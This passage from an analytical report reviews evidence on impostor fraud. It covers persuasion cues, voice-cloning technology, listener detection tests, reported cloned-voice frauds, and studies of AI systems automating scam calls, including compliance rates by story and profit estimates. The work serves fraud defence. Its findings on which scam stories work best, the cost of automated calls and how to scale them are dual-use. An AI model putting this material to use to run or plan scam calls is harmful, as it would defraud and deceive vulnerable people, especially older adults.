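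The experimental evidence for urgency is better. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (2025) cites experiments in which deadlines in fraudulent messages made students more likely to respond. In the survey, people who lost money also reported more time pressure. It is unclear how well the student results apply to an 80-year-old on the phone.

The evidence that secrecy helps impostors comes almost entirely from accounts of real frauds. DeLiema and colleagues describe offenders who tell their targets to speak to nobody and coach them on how to answer a bank clerk's questions. This would make sense if outsiders often stop frauds, but none of these studies compared the same approach with and without a demand for secrecy. Experiments outside fraud support gradual commitment, starting with Freedman and Fraser's 1966 work on the foot-in-the-door technique. Within fraud,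 the evidence for it is mostly interviews like Whitty's.

### What interrupts a fraud

Among the people in DeLiema and colleagues' survey who engaged with an offender, 20% said that an organisation, such as a bank or a money-transfer service, had stepped in or tried to. Of these, 51% avoided losing money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but about 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss (30 out of every 53). If x is the share who avoided a loss without any intervention, then

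0.20 × 51% + 0.80 × x = 56.6%, so x = 58%

People whose bank or shop stepped in did slightly worse than the rest, but the interventions may still have helped. Clerks tend to step in when someone is about to pay, and many of the other people had probably dropped out long before then. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare people who had got equally close to paying, ideally with the warning assigned at random.

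Talking to friends and relatives doesn't always protect people from fraud. Survey respondents who engaged with an offer and discussed it with nobody were more likely to lose money. But most of Whitty's interviewees said they hadn't believed a friend or relative who told them it was a fraud. In most cases where police told a victim about the fraud, the victim went back to the same offender or fell for another one. A relative's warning may work better when the impostor is a stranger who has just called than when the victim has loved them for months.

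Sharevski and colleagues tested a warning that comes during the call. They recruited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans for an interview about unsolicited messages, and placed an automated scam call to each participant the day before the interview. The call either offered a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, and it asked the person to press 1. A third of the participants got no warning, a third first heard a voice say that the call was likely a scam, and the rest also heard a reason, such as that banks never rush customers into changing an account.

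None of the 24 people who got no warning complied with the scam call by pressing 1, while 2 of the 48 who got a warning did. One of those two made a mistake with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Because nobody complied without a warning, the experiment couldn't have shown that warnings work, although Sharevski and colleagues conclude that they do. Most calls were declined or went to voicemail. Of the people who picked up, all 7 without a warning hung up, compared with 17 of the 19 who heard one.

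The 72 interview participants described what made them suspicious of a call. Fifty-two checked whether they knew the number, 44 used their phone's "Scam Likely" label, and 34 looked at the area code. Thirty treated a recorded or artificial voice as a sign of a scam, a cue that will become less useful as synthetic speech improves. Some judged the caller's story. For instance, one blind participant noted that callers kept offering car insurance.

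### Can victims' accounts show what caused a fraud?

In that study, many people who hung up after a warning said they did so because of it. But everyone who picked up without a warning also hung up, so the people who were warned might have hung up anyway. Victims' explanations have a similar weakness. Researchers collect them after the event, usually without any record of failed attempts, so the explanations can show that a cue was present but not that it made a difference.

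Suppose that 90% of victims say the offender rushed them. To find out whether rushing people helps, we also need to know how common it is among all attempts:

P(loss | rushed) / P(loss | not rushed) = (90% / 10%) × P(not rushed) / P(rushed)

Nearly every victim remembers being rushed, but whether rushed targets are more likely to lose money depends on how many of all targets offenders rush. If offenders rush 60%, rushed targets are six times as likely to lose money as the others. If they rush 90%, both groups are equally likely to lose money. If they rush 95%, rushed targets are only about half as likely to lose money as the others.

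Failed attempts do get left out. When *The Real Hustle* staged a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one woman refused to give anything useful, and the producer cut her from the programme despite Wilson's protests. Genuine calls are left out too. *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection* points out that legitimate callers can also be urgent or authoritative, while some fraudulent calls are low-pressure.

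Some studies include failed impersonations. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, based on interviews in Hong Kong, describes callers who say "uncle, uncle" and wait for the target to guess a name. One man kept asking who was calling and never got an answer. The trick depends on the target supplying the false identity. That would be easy to miss in an account from someone who had guessed a nephew's name straight away.

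DeLiema and colleagues also included people who hadn't lost money, which solves part of the problem. But those who had lost money already knew the outcome, and may have remembered the offender as more official or more frightening than he seemed at the time. The Chicago experiment avoided this by recording what people did, and the Arizona calls also varied the cues at random.

The objection is right about causes, but victims' accounts can still disprove general claims. For example, one man spotted one romance fraud while believing in another, which shows that knowing about such scams doesn't always protect people. Interviews are also almost the only source on frauds that last for months.

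Offenders would know better what works, because they see their failures as well as their successes. FINRA's *New research examines why some consumers are more vulnerable* describes interviews with two men who had used the fake tax scam in an overseas call centre. Their recollections aren't enough to establish what works, but a call centre's complete records might be.

The table grades each cue by the evidence that it makes people trust or obey an impostor. The last column shows which kind of AI system can produce the cue, even if not as well as a person.

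| Cue | Strength of evidence | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar institution with a fitting pretext | Strong for the two together: randomised calls | Language model |
| Request that seems harmless | Fairly strong: live test calls | Language model |
| Urgency | Moderate: experiments with students, survey | Language model |
| Authority | Mixed: common in real frauds, no significant effect in the office-key experiment | Language model (wording), voice system (manner) |
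| Small requests before large ones | Weak for fraud: interviews, experiments on other requests | Language model |
| Weeks or months of rapport | Weak: interviews | Language model |
| Secrecy | Weak: accounts of real frauds | Language model |
| Voice of someone the target knows | Weak: one small experiment that also faked the number | Voice system |
| Familiar number or name on the screen | Weak: people say they check it, but the test of a displayed name was inconclusive | Neither |

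## Cloned voices: listening tests and recorded frauds

A familiar voice may be one of the strongest cues an impostor can fake, but researchers have tested this on a call in only one small experiment. Most researchers have instead tested whether strangers can tell a clone from a real voice in a short recording, which is easier to arrange.

### How voice cloning works

A cloning system first turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds. A speech generator then uses the embedding to read a text aloud in something close to the speaker's voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that needs only about three seconds of the speaker's speech, presumably because its developers had already trained it on more than 5 million hours of other speech.

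A person can type the words that a cloned voice speaks, or a language model can write them. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that some systems can also apply the cloned voice to a recording of another person, so that an offender's own sentences come out in the voice of the target's boss. The quality of the voice is therefore separate from the quality of the words. For example, an excellent clone can read out a bad script, or a persuasive language model can speak in a stock voice that imitates nobody. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to combining a cloned voice with a language model, since Qwen3-TTS can produce its first sound in about a tenth of a second.

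Engineers usually measure how close a clone is to the speaker with a similarity score. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes the standard method, in which a separate speaker-recognition program turns the original and the clone into embeddings *a* and *b* and compares their directions:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The maximum score is 1, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of listeners would accept the clone. Researchers can only find that out by playing the clone to people. Scores from different tests also aren't comparable.

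### Clones of strangers' voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They made each clone from the speaker's answers to just two prompts. They then ran two experiments with different listeners.

In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic.

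| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real recordings of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

The 11% shows that listeners weren't just answering "same person" every time. But the clones weren't perfect, since only 27% of listeners accepted every pair that included a clone, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair.

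In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, but they also labelled 32.6% of the real voices as AI. From these averages we can estimate d′, where z stands for the conversion to normal units:

d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) = 0.27 + 0.45 = about 0.7

This is better than guessing, but not by enough to be much use on the phone.

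The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it on live calls. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so it is unclear whether the length or the unscripted speech helped.

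Listeners did even worse in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty people labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, which gave a d′ of 0.10. In a second experiment with 50 others, the figures were 70% and 72%. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech and regenerated clips with obvious faults, as a careful fraudster might. They also cut breaths and background noise from every recording, which may have removed some signs that a voice was real. ElevenLabs voices that weren't copies of anyone were easier to spot, and listeners labelled only about 40% of them as human.

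People are much better at spotting a cloned voice when they can compare it directly with the original. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners a real recording from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. Listeners picked the clone in 1% to 36% of pairs, depending on the system, compared with about 50% if they had been guessing. They noticed that the clones lacked background sounds and breathing and kept too steady a pace. A scam target, however, has no original recording to compare with the voice on the call.

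### Sixteen excerpts from scam calls

None of those clips sounded like fraud. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote the openings of four scam calls, two frightening (a bank and a tax office) and two attractive (a lottery and a television prize). A human speaker and a synthetic voice each performed every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two Americans labelled each clip as human, AI or unsure.

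On average, they got 6 of the 16 right, or 37.5%. Bhatti and colleagues call this significantly below the 50% they expected from chance. But they counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, so a person who guessed on some clips and answered "unsure" on the others would also be expected to score below 50%. Their results for individual clips imply that between 11% and 20% of all answers were "unsure", so guessing on the rest would give an expected score of 40% to 44%.

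That leaves a shortfall of about 2 to 7 percentage points. The particular recordings could easily explain it, since the test used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. Bhatti and colleagues also report a d′ of about zero. The safest reading is that listeners couldn't tell the voices apart.

Listeners often explained their answers by citing pauses, hesitations, stuttering, breathing and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human. These features couldn't help them tell the voices apart, because Bhatti and colleagues had written the same fillers and repetitions into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Listeners also thought emotion and changes of pace sounded human, and that flat or very smooth voices were artificial. More listeners chose "AI" than any other answer for 5 of the 8 human clips, and more chose "human" than any other answer for 6 of the 8 synthetic clips.

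People were often confident when they were wrong. Those who had taken part in security awareness programmes made 9.6 mistakes on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. Practice at identifying synthetic speech may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it.

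### Voices the listener knows

The synthetic voices in the scam excerpts were stock voices, so that test shows only whether a voice sounds human, not whether it sounds like a particular person. How much each matters depends on the fraud. Someone posing as a bank clerk doesn't need a clone, because the target has never heard the clerk. The voice may not even need to sound human, since the pay-office calls in Arizona succeeded with a synthetic voice from 2017. But someone who calls a mother posing as her daughter has to sound like the daughter.

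The first experiment by Barrington and colleagues did test whether listeners could tell whose voice it was, but the listeners compared two clips of a stranger heard seconds apart. A mother should be harder to fool because she has heard thousands of hours of her daughter's speech, but she may also be terrified and not thinking about AI, which should work against her.

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) tested whether knowing a speaker affects how people judge a clone of their voice. The study recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and real recordings of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. People who knew the speaker rated the clones about the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness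 and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Familiar listeners gave better ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the speaker. This suggests that friends notice inaccuracies that strangers miss, although a lower rating doesn't show that the listener realised the voice was fake.

In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people often recognised whose voice had been cloned, but the clone didn't evoke their broader impression of that person. Recognition may be enough for an impostor, even if the copy is imperfect.

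In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski and colleagues tested cloned voices on real phone calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call that seemed to come from that person's number. Participants in both roles thought the scam would work best with a family emergency, such as a grandchild under arrest or a relative in a car accident. The only immediate defence they saw was for families and friends to agree on a code word that a scammer couldn't guess.

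Fourteen participants are enough to show that such a call can convince people, and to learn what made it convincing. They can't provide a success rate, because only seven people received calls. Even if all seven had obeyed, the 95% confidence interval would start at the probability p for which

p⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.59

The true rate could then have been anywhere from 59% to 100%, and that range applies only to people like these volunteers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the familiar number.

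The most dangerous clones may be of people the target knows only moderately well. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schaub interviewed seven people who had experienced deepfake scams (frauds using AI-generated voices, images or video). The interviewees were quicker to believe impersonations of moderately familiar people, and checked them less often. This makes sense, because most people know a colleague's voice well enough to recognise it but not well enough to notice small errors, and few would phone a colleague's family to check. But seven interviews are too few to establish the pattern, and people who never discovered the deception couldn't have taken part.

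### Frauds attributed to voice clones

Police and news reports describe many frauds with cloned voices, but the evidence that a clone was involved is often thin.

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case from Martinez, California. One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro from an unknown number, said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours, while her daughter was at work, and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

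The only evidence of a clone in Arshad's account is that Del Mastro recognised the voice. She may well have been right, but the voice was crying and said only a few words, and the caller had already told her whose it was. The fraudsters in Hong Kong who say "uncle, uncle" deceive people without a clone. A recording of the call, or the software on a suspect's computer, would show whether the voice was cloned.

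A Florida case from October 2026 has slightly better evidence, because the scammers left a voicemail. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that the message used the voice of Steve Moser of the Osceola County sheriff's office, and that the scammers also used his picture. The county's sheriff, Chris Blackmon, said publicly that the voice was a clone. Blackmon presumably knows how Moser sounds, and officers can replay a voicemail. Still, Cole mentions no technical analysis, and a human mimic could have left the message. Cole reports no financial loss.

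Cole also mentions a much larger fraud from February 2026, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. The article doesn't explain how anyone established that the voice was synthetic.

The use of a cloned voice is far more certain in an older case, unrelated to stealing money, because we know who made the clone. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician named Paul Carpenter produced the audio with ElevenLabs for $150, and that Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, received a $6 million fine.

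Making a clone without permission is usually easy. Arshad cites a 2025 assessment by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, which found that four of six cloning products let its researchers copy a voice from public audio. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the legal right to do so.

There seems to be no official estimate of the share of impostor fraud that involves synthetic voices. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI covers all kinds of crime. Arshad also reports a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, but that figure covers every kind of scam.

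A survey of victims couldn't easily produce a reliable figure, because people are so bad at recognising clones. Suppose that victims made the same errors as listeners in the second experiment by Barrington and colleagues. If s is the true share of calls with cloned voices, the share of victims who report one would be

reported share = 0.608 × s + 0.326 × (1 − s)

If victims judged voices the way people told to listen for AI do, about a third would say that a caller had used a clone even if none had. Real victims are probably much less suspicious, so they would raise fewer false alarms and also miss more clones. Correcting a survey for these errors requires knowing how often victims make each one.

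### Do larger speech models make better clones?

Several developers have compared speech models of different sizes, mostly by similarity score. Larger models often do better, but the gain depends on how developers train them.

The clearest evidence that model size matters comes from *DiTAR* (2025), which trained every version of its model on the same 280,000 hours of speech. Similarity and word accuracy both improved steadily as the model grew from 0.1 billion to 1 billion parameters. *WavTTS* (2026) found that roughly doubling the model's size brought a clear gain with 100,000 hours of training speech, but a slight loss with only 585 hours. More training speech also helps when model size stays the same, though *Emilia* (2025) found diminishing returns as the training set grew from 5,000 to 134,000 hours.

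Qwen3-TTS comes in two versions that divide speech into units of different lengths, and each version comes in two sizes. The larger model matched the speaker's voice more closely than the smaller one in only 3 of 10 languages in one version and 6 of 10 in the other. On average, almost tripling the size made no difference to similarity, but the larger model made fewer word errors in 15 of the 20 comparisons. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), by another team, found that the smaller Qwen model came closer to the speaker than the larger one.

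Scores follow model size even less consistently across different developers' systems. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for about 20 systems. On the English test, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.709, while two models with 0.1 billion scored 0.499 and 0.697. The highest score, 0.753, came from Guan and colleagues' own model, which has about 0.6 billion parameters. It had scored 0.738 before a final round of post-training, which improved the clones without changing the model's size.

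The table shows the scores for related models of different sizes. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Models | Parameters | Similarity, smaller model | Similarity, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavTTS, 100,000 hours of training speech | 0.34 and 0.67 billion | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| WavTTS, 585 hours | 0.34 and 0.67 billion | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-TTS, 25 units a second, average of 10 languages | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 0.767 | 0.765 |
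| Qwen3-TTS, 12.5 units a second, average of 10 languages | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| MOSS-TTS, English | 0.1 and 8 billion | 0.499 | 0.709 |

*Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, also shows a large gap. A model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 0.64 when cloning voices from English recordings, while the developers' own model, with 488 million, scored 0.41. But the two models differ in more than size, and the developers measured the smaller one before its second stage of training.

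Tests with listeners might give a different answer, because similarity scores don't measure how human a clone sounds. The four systems that Baroudi and colleagues tested ranged from 0.34 to 1.7 billion parameters. The largest, a Qwen3-TTS model, fooled listeners most often (27% or 36% of pairs, depending on the cloning method), and the smallest, F5-TTS, fooled them least often (1%). This is consistent with larger models being more convincing, but the systems came from different developers. F5-TTS also had the best automatic score for likeness to the speaker on the same meeting recordings, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people will be fooled.

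None of these comparisons used listeners who knew the speaker, so they can't show whether a larger model would be better at fooling a relative. They do show that a good clone doesn't require a very large model. An offender could use a small speech model for the voice and a much larger language model for the words. Any benefit from the larger model would then come from what the caller says and how well the caller answers questions.

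## Scam calls by six AI voice systems, tested on 4,100 adults

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, asked people whether a scam caller sounded human and whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across all the AI scam calls, 16.5% said they would comply or weren't sure. The best AI voices did about as well as human ones, although the study could easily have missed quite large differences.

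### How the study worked

Heiding and colleagues recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person judged a single recording or transcript.

The calls used five scam stories: a supposed problem with a Mastercard account, another with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress, played by a cloned voice. The AI voices came from six systems: Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Recordings of real people provided the human baseline.

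Participants used five-point scales to rate, among other things, how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed. Heiding and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about their reasoning.

Some participants heard a neutral, scam-free recording. They rated Sesame as significantly more human than the Llama, OpenAI and Gemini voices, and not significantly different from a real person. A cloned ElevenLabs voice also matched the human level. Ratings were lower when the caller was running a scam, even when participants read a transcript instead of hearing the call, so people were probably reacting to the story rather than to faults in the voice.

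These comparisons aren't very precise. If the 4,100 people were split evenly, each condition had about 111. If the compliance rate in one condition were 16.5%, the rate in another would have to be about 32% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The six systems also come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so their ranking can't show whether larger models impersonate people better.

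### Which stories worked

The story made a large difference. Heiding and colleagues report odds ratios that compare each story with the Mastercard one. We can turn these into approximate percentages by starting from the cloned sister, who got a "yes" or "unsure" from 36.1% of listeners:

odds for the sister = 0.361 / 0.639 = 0.565

odds for Mastercard = 0.565 / 5.33 = 0.106, or a probability of about 10%

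| Story | Odds ratio against Mastercard | Approximate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | 1 | 10% |
| Gmail | no significant difference | – |
| Donation | about 3 | 24% |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | 25% |
| Cloned sister | 5.33 | 36% |

The sister story was therefore almost four times as likely to succeed as the Mastercard story, not five. The 16.5% is an average over all the stories, so it would have been higher for the same population if the study had used more calls from a sister and fewer about account problems.

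The clearest comparison is between the donation and Mastercard stories. The same five AI voices performed both, so differences between voices can't explain the gap between the two stories. The gap may not be entirely due to impersonation, though, since someone might give money to a cause without thinking much about who is calling.

The sister story changed both the plot and the voice, so its odds ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the cloned voice. Because Heiding and colleagues prepared the recordings in advance, participants presumably had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's. The 36.1% therefore doesn't measure how often a clone of a real sister would fool her family.

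A human voice asking for a donation did nearly as well as the cloned sister, with 32.6%. That is higher than the roughly 24% for the donation story as a whole. Human voices might still have had an advantage over AI voices, but chance could also explain the gap, because with 111 listeners the 95% confidence interval around 32.6% runs from about 24% to 41%.

### Persuasive callers and human-sounding ones

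Rated persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not the listener thought the caller was human. Heiding and colleagues infer that the content and delivery of a message matter more than a perfect voice.

The ratings are weak evidence for this inference, though it is plausible. The same people rated the caller and said whether they would comply, and rating a caller as persuasive is nearly the same as saying "I might do it". Asking whether the voice sounds human overlaps much less with asking whether they would comply. All the ratings also rose and fell together, so someone who liked the caller probably gave high marks for everything.

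The randomised comparison of stories is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. With the same set of voices, changing the story from Mastercard to a donation roughly tripled the odds of compliance. This fits the success of the pay-office calls in Arizona. It also suggests that an offender with a good speech model might gain more from a better language model than from a better voice, although the study didn't compare language models directly.

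### Listeners suspected human callers too

Participants identified the AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but this overstates how well they could tell AI from human voices. They correctly identified the human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. If all their other answers were "AI", they called the human voices AI 54% to 76% of the time.

The d′ measure, which separates the ability to tell voices apart from general suspicion, is then between

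z(0.703) − z(0.542) = 0.53 − 0.11 = about 0.4

and

z(0.703) − z(0.757) = 0.53 − 0.70 = about −0.2

The negative value means listeners identified human voices as AI more often than they identified AI voices as AI. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI voices, these rates would give an accuracy of 47% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This calculation assumes that listeners had to choose between "human" and "AI". If they could also answer "unsure", they called fewer human voices AI, and the true d′ is higher. Either way, most listeners did not recognise the human callers as human.

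The 70.3% is easy to misread because it resembles figures from other listening tests. Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier study with an accuracy of 70.4%, but that measured how well people told real voices from clones. People may also be becoming more suspicious of voices in general. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found that accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes had stayed about the same.

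Heiding and colleagues also report several lower accuracy figures:

| What participants judged, or who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI voices, all systems | 70.3% |
| AI voices, Sesame only | 66.3% |
| Transcripts | 53.0% |
| People who never use AI | 54.4% |
| People who use AI often or very often | 51.2% |
| People who never use voice assistants | 53.9% |
| People who often use voice assistants | 46.1% |

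The group results are supposed to measure how well people detected AI voices, but they are hard to reconcile with the 70.3%. An average must lie between the highest and lowest groups, so occasional users would have had to do far better than both people who never use AI and frequent users. The group figures more likely include transcripts or human voices. Even so, they contain no evidence that experience with AI helps people detect it.

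### What a survey answer can predict

No participant lost money or talked to a caller, so the 16.5% isn't a success rate for scam calls. Some features of the study raise the figure and others lower it.

Counting "unsure" answers as compliance raises the compliance rate. If half of the answers counted as compliance were "unsure", only about 8% of participants said they would obey. Some of the undecided might give in on a real call, especially if the caller kept pressing, but others would hang up or call a relative.

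The direction of the bias from asking a hypothetical question is harder to judge. The answers may understate the danger, because people like to think they would see through a scam and nobody in the study was half asleep or afraid for a relative. But they may also overstate the overall rate, because participants could promise to help an imaginary sister without having to do it. Refusing her also looks worse than refusing Mastercard, so the survey may exaggerate the difference between these stories too.

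The questions about AI probably made people more suspicious than they would be on the phone, at least if they knew about the questions before answering. A recording also can't respond to an objection, whereas a live caller can change the story or calm the target down. Both make the estimate too low. But listeners also can't ask a recording for the family dog's name, a question that might expose an impostor at once.

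Using recordings instead of live conversations probably makes AI look better compared with people. A recording leaves out awkward delays and misunderstandings, and gives a human caller no chance to improvise. Equal results for an AI recording and a human one therefore don't show that an AI agent and a human fraudster would do equally well on a live call.

Finally, every participant received the whole message. In the Chicago experiment with older adults, only 203 of 644 people ever responded to the fake agency. If the same share of targets heard a scam call and 16.5% of them complied, the rate per target would be

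203/644 × 16.5% = about 5.2%

even before a bank had the chance to stop a payment. The comparisons between AI voices performing the same story are more reliable than any of these rates, because most of the biases affect each voice about equally.

### An earlier trial with live AI calls

An older experiment did let people talk to an AI caller. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each person received three automated calls and had a page of company information to help answer them. Two calls had harmless purposes, such as delivering a parcel. In the other, an impostor tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all fictitious.

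Figueiredo and colleagues tested four groups of 60 people, one after another, and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. Within each group, 20 people got each request. In total, 124 of the 240 people (52%) gave the impostor what it wanted.

| Instruction to the "secretary" | Gave direct number | Gave Social Security number | Gave password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
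| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Phone fraudsters have already attacked the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Role-play almost certainly inflated these numbers. Participants risked nothing by giving out an invented Social Security number, and their task was to answer callers' questions. Half of those asked for the number gave it, compared with 1 in 58 of the students in Irvine, who were asked for their real numbers. Even in the group with the strongest warning, 8 of 20 disclosed it.

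The trial had no human callers, because Figueiredo and colleagues didn't have the staff for hundreds of calls. It can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have. The drop from 77% to 33% suggests that warnings help, but the researchers didn't assign people to the four groups at random.

The trial does show how a conversation can help or expose an AI impostor. The system answered unexpected questions and made up an email address or a job title when the call required one. But one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, and hung up when the system invented one. In another call, it introduced itself by the name of the person it was calling. It also interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and in a quarter of calls its replies took more than 2.1 seconds on average.

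After learning that the callers had been AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges, though some may have believed this only in hindsight. Only 18% said they had noticed late or not at all, yet 52% disclosed something, so many people must have given information to a caller they suspected was a machine. A scam can work even if the caller sounds artificial, particularly now that real companies use automated callers. People who thought the voice was realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose the secret, but the correlation was weak (0.195, where 1 is perfect).

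The system with these faults was built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the trial is useful mainly as a record of what an automated caller could already do then.

### What an AI caller earns

Heiding and colleagues also estimate what scam calls would earn. A human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems (Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs) would make between $1 and $3. The other three would lose money. The basic calculation is

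profit per hour = calls per hour × compliance rate × average takings per success − cost per hour

The profit is small, so it depends heavily on the compliance rate. The next table uses invented costs and takings chosen to match the published results. At the starting compliance rate, every caller brings in $10 an hour. An American caller costs $37 an hour, an AI system costs $8, and a caller in a low-wage country costs $2.

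| Compliance rate | American caller | AI system | Low-wage caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the starting rate | −$32 | −$3 | +$3 |
| 20% lower | −$29 | $0 | +$6 |
| Starting rate | −$27 | +$2 | +$8 |
| Twice the starting rate | −$17 | +$12 | +$18 |

In this example, a 20% fall in compliance eliminates the AI system's profit. Counting "unsure" answers as successes could easily cause an error of that size. The American caller would need 3.7 times the starting rate to break even.

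Comparing AI with callers paid American wages also makes it look better than it would against many real scam operations. Heiding has said that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but he expects this to change in the coming years. To be more profitable than the best AI system, which makes $3 an hour, that worker would have to take in more than $5 an hour. If the American caller differs only in pay, the same figure applies to them.

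The costs in the older trial support the point about wages. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a scam call cost about $0.39. The calls lasted 109 seconds on average, so an hour of talking would cost nearly $13. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of the cost, so cheaper synthetic voices would reduce it the most.

They calculate that each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the target. (Their conclusion gives $0.38 to $1.13, but the cost per call divided by the success rates supports the first range.) These are prices for fictitious secrets. At the success rate in Irvine, a real Social Security number would have cost

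$0.385 × 58 = about $22

Automation also has a starting cost, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. They calculate how long one system would take to earn this back, and their figures imply that it calls 24 hours a day. Few Americans would welcome a call from Mastercard at night, so the table adds the result for eight hours a day. It also adds the result for 100 copies calling at once.

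| System | Implied profit per hour | Days to recover the cost, 24 hours a day | Eight hours a day | 100 copies, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 | 678 | 7 |
| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 | 846 | 8 |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 | 1,965 | 20 |

Even the most profitable system would take almost two years to pay for itself if the offender ran a single copy for eight hours a day. A hundred copies could do so in a week, because the offender builds the system only once, whereas a call centre has to find, train and pay each human caller.

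The last column assumes that the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. Later copies could earn less, because phone companies may block the numbers and the offender needs bank accounts to move the money. The ranking of the three systems is also less certain than the decimal places make it look. ElevenLabs supplied the voice for the cloned-sister story, so if its estimated profit is based on that story, the profit partly reflects the story's success and not just the quality of the voice.

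Email has different economics because each additional message costs very little. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, put the cost at about four cents per message and found that an automated campaign could break even with as few as 2,859 targets if enough of them fell for it. Heiding says AI is more cost-efficient for email than even scammers in lower-income countries. For phone calls, the evidence suggests that AI had become more cost-efficient than expensive human labour, but not yet than the cheapest labour.

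Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. The estimates are too uncertain to show that AI calls are already profitable, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact profit margin. If synthetic speech gets cheaper, the same scripts and voices could become profitable even if they persuade no more people. This is a reason for a danger threshold to include cost as well as success rates.

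## Impersonation in writing: emails, imitated style and week-long chats

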